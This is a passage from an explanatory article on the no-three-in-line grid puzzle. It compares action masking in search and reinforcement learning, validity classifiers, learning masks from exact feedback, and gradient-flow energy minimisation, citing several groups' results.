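Computing the mask from scratch is slow on large grids. For each of the n² cells, the program compares the directions to up to 2n existing points, so the work grows in proportion to n³. A new point never makes a forbidden cell permitted again, so Zhang and colleagues keep the old list of permitted cells and remove only those on lines through the new point and each earlier one. There are at most 2n such lines with at most n cells each, so the work falls to the order of n².

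The measured saving was smaller than this suggests. The update cut total running time by 27% at n = 30 and by 40% at n = 70.

#### What each part contributed

Zhang and colleagues added the parts one by one and ran each version 20 times. The table gives the average number of points at n = 30 and n = 70, where the upper limits are 60 and 140, and the average running time for the larger grid.

| Version | Points, n = 30 | Points, n = 70 | Hours, n = 70 |
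|---|---|---|---|
| All empty cells allowed, stop at a violation | 45.0 | 64.8 | 0.3 |
| Permitted cells only, computed from scratch | 53.2 | 119.2 | 15.2 |
| Permitted cells, updated after each point | 53.5 | 119.2 | 9.2 |
| One of each set of mirrored or rotated placements | 53.5 | 119.2 | 9.2 |
| Four points at a time by quarter turns | 56.1 | 124.8 | 2.1 |
| Full method | 54.9 | 124.3 | 1.9 |

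Restricting the search to permitted cells almost doubled the number of points at n = 70. But all versions ran the same number of trials per placement, so the masked version used about 50 times as much computing time as the first. Without the mask, a random trial is quick but uninformative because it soon hits a forbidden cell and stops. The version with quarter turns is a fairer comparison, since it took only about seven times as long as the first and found 60 more points.

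The program used symmetry in two ways. First, it skipped placements that are equivalent under rotation or reflection. This removes almost seven eighths of the options on an empty grid, but it made no measurable difference overall because most grids have no symmetry left after a few placements. Second, it added a point together with its three images under quarter turns whenever all four fit, and otherwise added the point alone. This improved both the result and the running time because it keeps the grid symmetrical for longer and shortens the search.

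The choice of symmetry matters. Reflections across the horizontal or vertical axis did badly, probably because a point and its mirror image lie in the same column or row and fill the two places allowed there.

#### Results on large grids

In the main experiments, the best arrangements had about 1.8 points per row on every grid from 82 × 82 to 119 × 119, close to the conjectured long-run value of 1.81. The largest grid held 216 points out of a possible 238. Each search ran on one processor core with 6 GB of memory for at most 14 days. These are the best results from all available runs, so a typical run may find fewer points.

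These were the best arrangements anyone had found for those grids, but the method is not a good way to find full solutions. At n = 30, where full solutions have been known for decades, it averaged about five points short. No trial could break the rule, so the entire shortfall came from dead ends.

When Zhang and colleagues allowed three points on a line and forbade only four, the same kind of search reached the upper limit of 3n points on every n × n grid from 3 × 3 to 100 × 100. Masking works the same way in both puzzles, but the looser rule forbids far fewer cells.

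None of this measures what masked PPO would achieve, because the search has no neural network and learns nothing it could carry over to another grid. It also runs thousands of trials before each placement, while a trained policy would have to recognise a dangerous opening from the grid alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a network to guide the search, as AlphaZero does, but leave this to future work.

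A direct test of masked PPO would take little compute. It would repeat the 11 × 11 experiment with the full mask, end each episode when no permitted cell remains, and record how many points the agent places. If the agent still placed 19 to 21 points, the next step would be a mask that also looks ahead, or a tree search guided by the trained policy.

### Masks that the agent has to learn

Sometimes a program can compute the mask in a simulator but not where the agent will be deployed. For such cases, Zabounidis and colleagues add a *validity classifier* to the policy network. It shares the network's hidden layers and predicts whether each action is valid. During training, the agent uses the true mask, which also provides the classifier's labels. After training, the classifier's predictions can replace the mask.

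The table shows the scores of their largest network in Craftax, averaged over four seeds.

| Training | Score with the true mask | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | – | 43.9 |
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and classifier | 48.8 | 43.2, using predictions |

Replacing the true mask with predictions lowered the agent's score by 11%, from 48.8 to 43.2. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of 2% because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the score of the agent trained without a mask. That agent took longer to learn but ended up doing about as well as the one using predictions. With their simplest network, the agent using the classifier's predictions scored slightly higher than the one trained without a mask, 28.6 against 26.9.

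To perform this well, the classifier needed a training objective that gives more weight to errors that would change what the policy does. Wrongly forbidding an action does harm only if the agent would otherwise have taken it. With a standard objective that concentrates on difficult predictions, the score without the true mask was only 21.2.

Even a very accurate classifier may be too unreliable for a hard constraint. If an agent had a 1% chance of choosing a wrongly permitted cell at each of 22 placements, it would break the rule in about 20% of episodes.

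#### Learning from exact feedback

In other tasks nobody knows the mask in advance, or computing it takes too long. An engineer may need a lengthy simulation to find out whether one change to a building design is allowed. Reboul and colleagues study how few mistakes an agent can make while learning such a mask. In their model, each action in each state has a known list of d features, and its validity depends on a score

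$$\phi(s,a)^\top u^*,$$

where φ(s, a) is the list of features and u* is an unknown list of weights. The action is valid if the score is positive. An attempt reveals the exact score, and an invalid one ends the episode.

With two features, two attempts can be enough to determine the weights. Suppose an action with features (1, 0) has a score of 2 and one with features (0, 1) has a score of −3. The weights must then be 2 and −3, so an action with features (1, 1) has a score of −1, and the agent can rule it out without trying it. In general, each attempt gives one linear equation, and d independent equations determine all d weights. An agent that skips every action it can already show to be invalid therefore makes at most d mistakes.

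If the return from an episode is at most H, the total loss is at most dH. Reboul and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because on some tasks any algorithm loses at least (d − 1)H/4 given enough episodes. Their first algorithm achieves the upper bound by always assuming the most favourable mask that fits the evidence so far.

That optimism can waste reward when the agent could learn the same thing from a less risky test. In one of their examples, a correct first action leads to a total reward of 10, and an invalid one ends the episode with nothing. A third kind of action leads down a corridor that gives a reward of 8, and at the end the agent can test the same unknown weights. A failed test there loses 2 compared with the best possible episode, while a failed first action loses 10. The optimistic algorithm never uses the corridor, because any untried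 first action might be the correct one. A second algorithm uses it, because it weighs the reward it would give up against the chance of learning something. In simulations with small random tasks, the second algorithm usually lost less reward than the optimistic one, especially when it could start from the mask of a similar task.

An agent need never repeat a mistake if the feedback is exact. In the grid puzzle, suppose a program doesn't know the rule about lines, but after each violation it learns which three points caused it. It could store these triples and forbid any cell that would complete a stored one. The 11 × 11 grid has 6,992 triples of cells in a line, so the program, unlike PPO, could break the rule at most 6,992 times, however long it trained. In a run of 455,000 episodes, that would be at most one violation per 65 episodes on average.

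### Moving all the points at once

The fourth method that Ramanathan and colleagues added in 2026 turns the puzzle into *energy minimisation*. The program describes an arrangement with continuous numbers and uses a formula to give it an energy, which is lowest for a full solution. It then gradually changes the numbers in the direction that lowers the energy fastest, a process known as gradient flow. Because this method has no sequence of moves, it needs neither a mask nor a policy.

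A simple energy of this kind (an illustration, which may differ from theirs) gives every cell c a value $x_c$ between 0 for empty and 1 for full:

$$E=\sum_{\text{triples in line}}x_a x_b x_c+\Big(\sum_c x_c-2n\Big)^2+\sum_c x_c(1-x_c).$$

The first term penalises lines of three, the second a wrong number of points, and the third cells that are neither full nor empty. The energy is zero exactly when the arrangement is a full solution. If three cells in a line have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the first term pushes them down at rates of 0.24, 0.27 and 0.72, so the cell closest to empty falls fastest.

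Such an energy is a penalty for violations, but the program can calculate its gradient directly from the formula. It doesn't have to sample episodes until one succeeds, so the signal doesn't weaken when successes are rare. The program can also undo a bad choice, since a full cell can become empty again, but it can get stuck in an arrangement that no small change improves.

Ramanathan and colleagues did not restrict the search to symmetrical arrangements. The gap between nine successes in ten runs on the 18 × 18 grid and none on the 17 × 17 grid is too large to be chance, and its cause is unclear. On the smaller grid, they could reproduce a success from only one random starting point. Still, if each run there had a 10% chance of success, all ten would fail 35% of the time. A program can check every result against the rule, so a method with that success rate would only need more restarts to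 find a solution.
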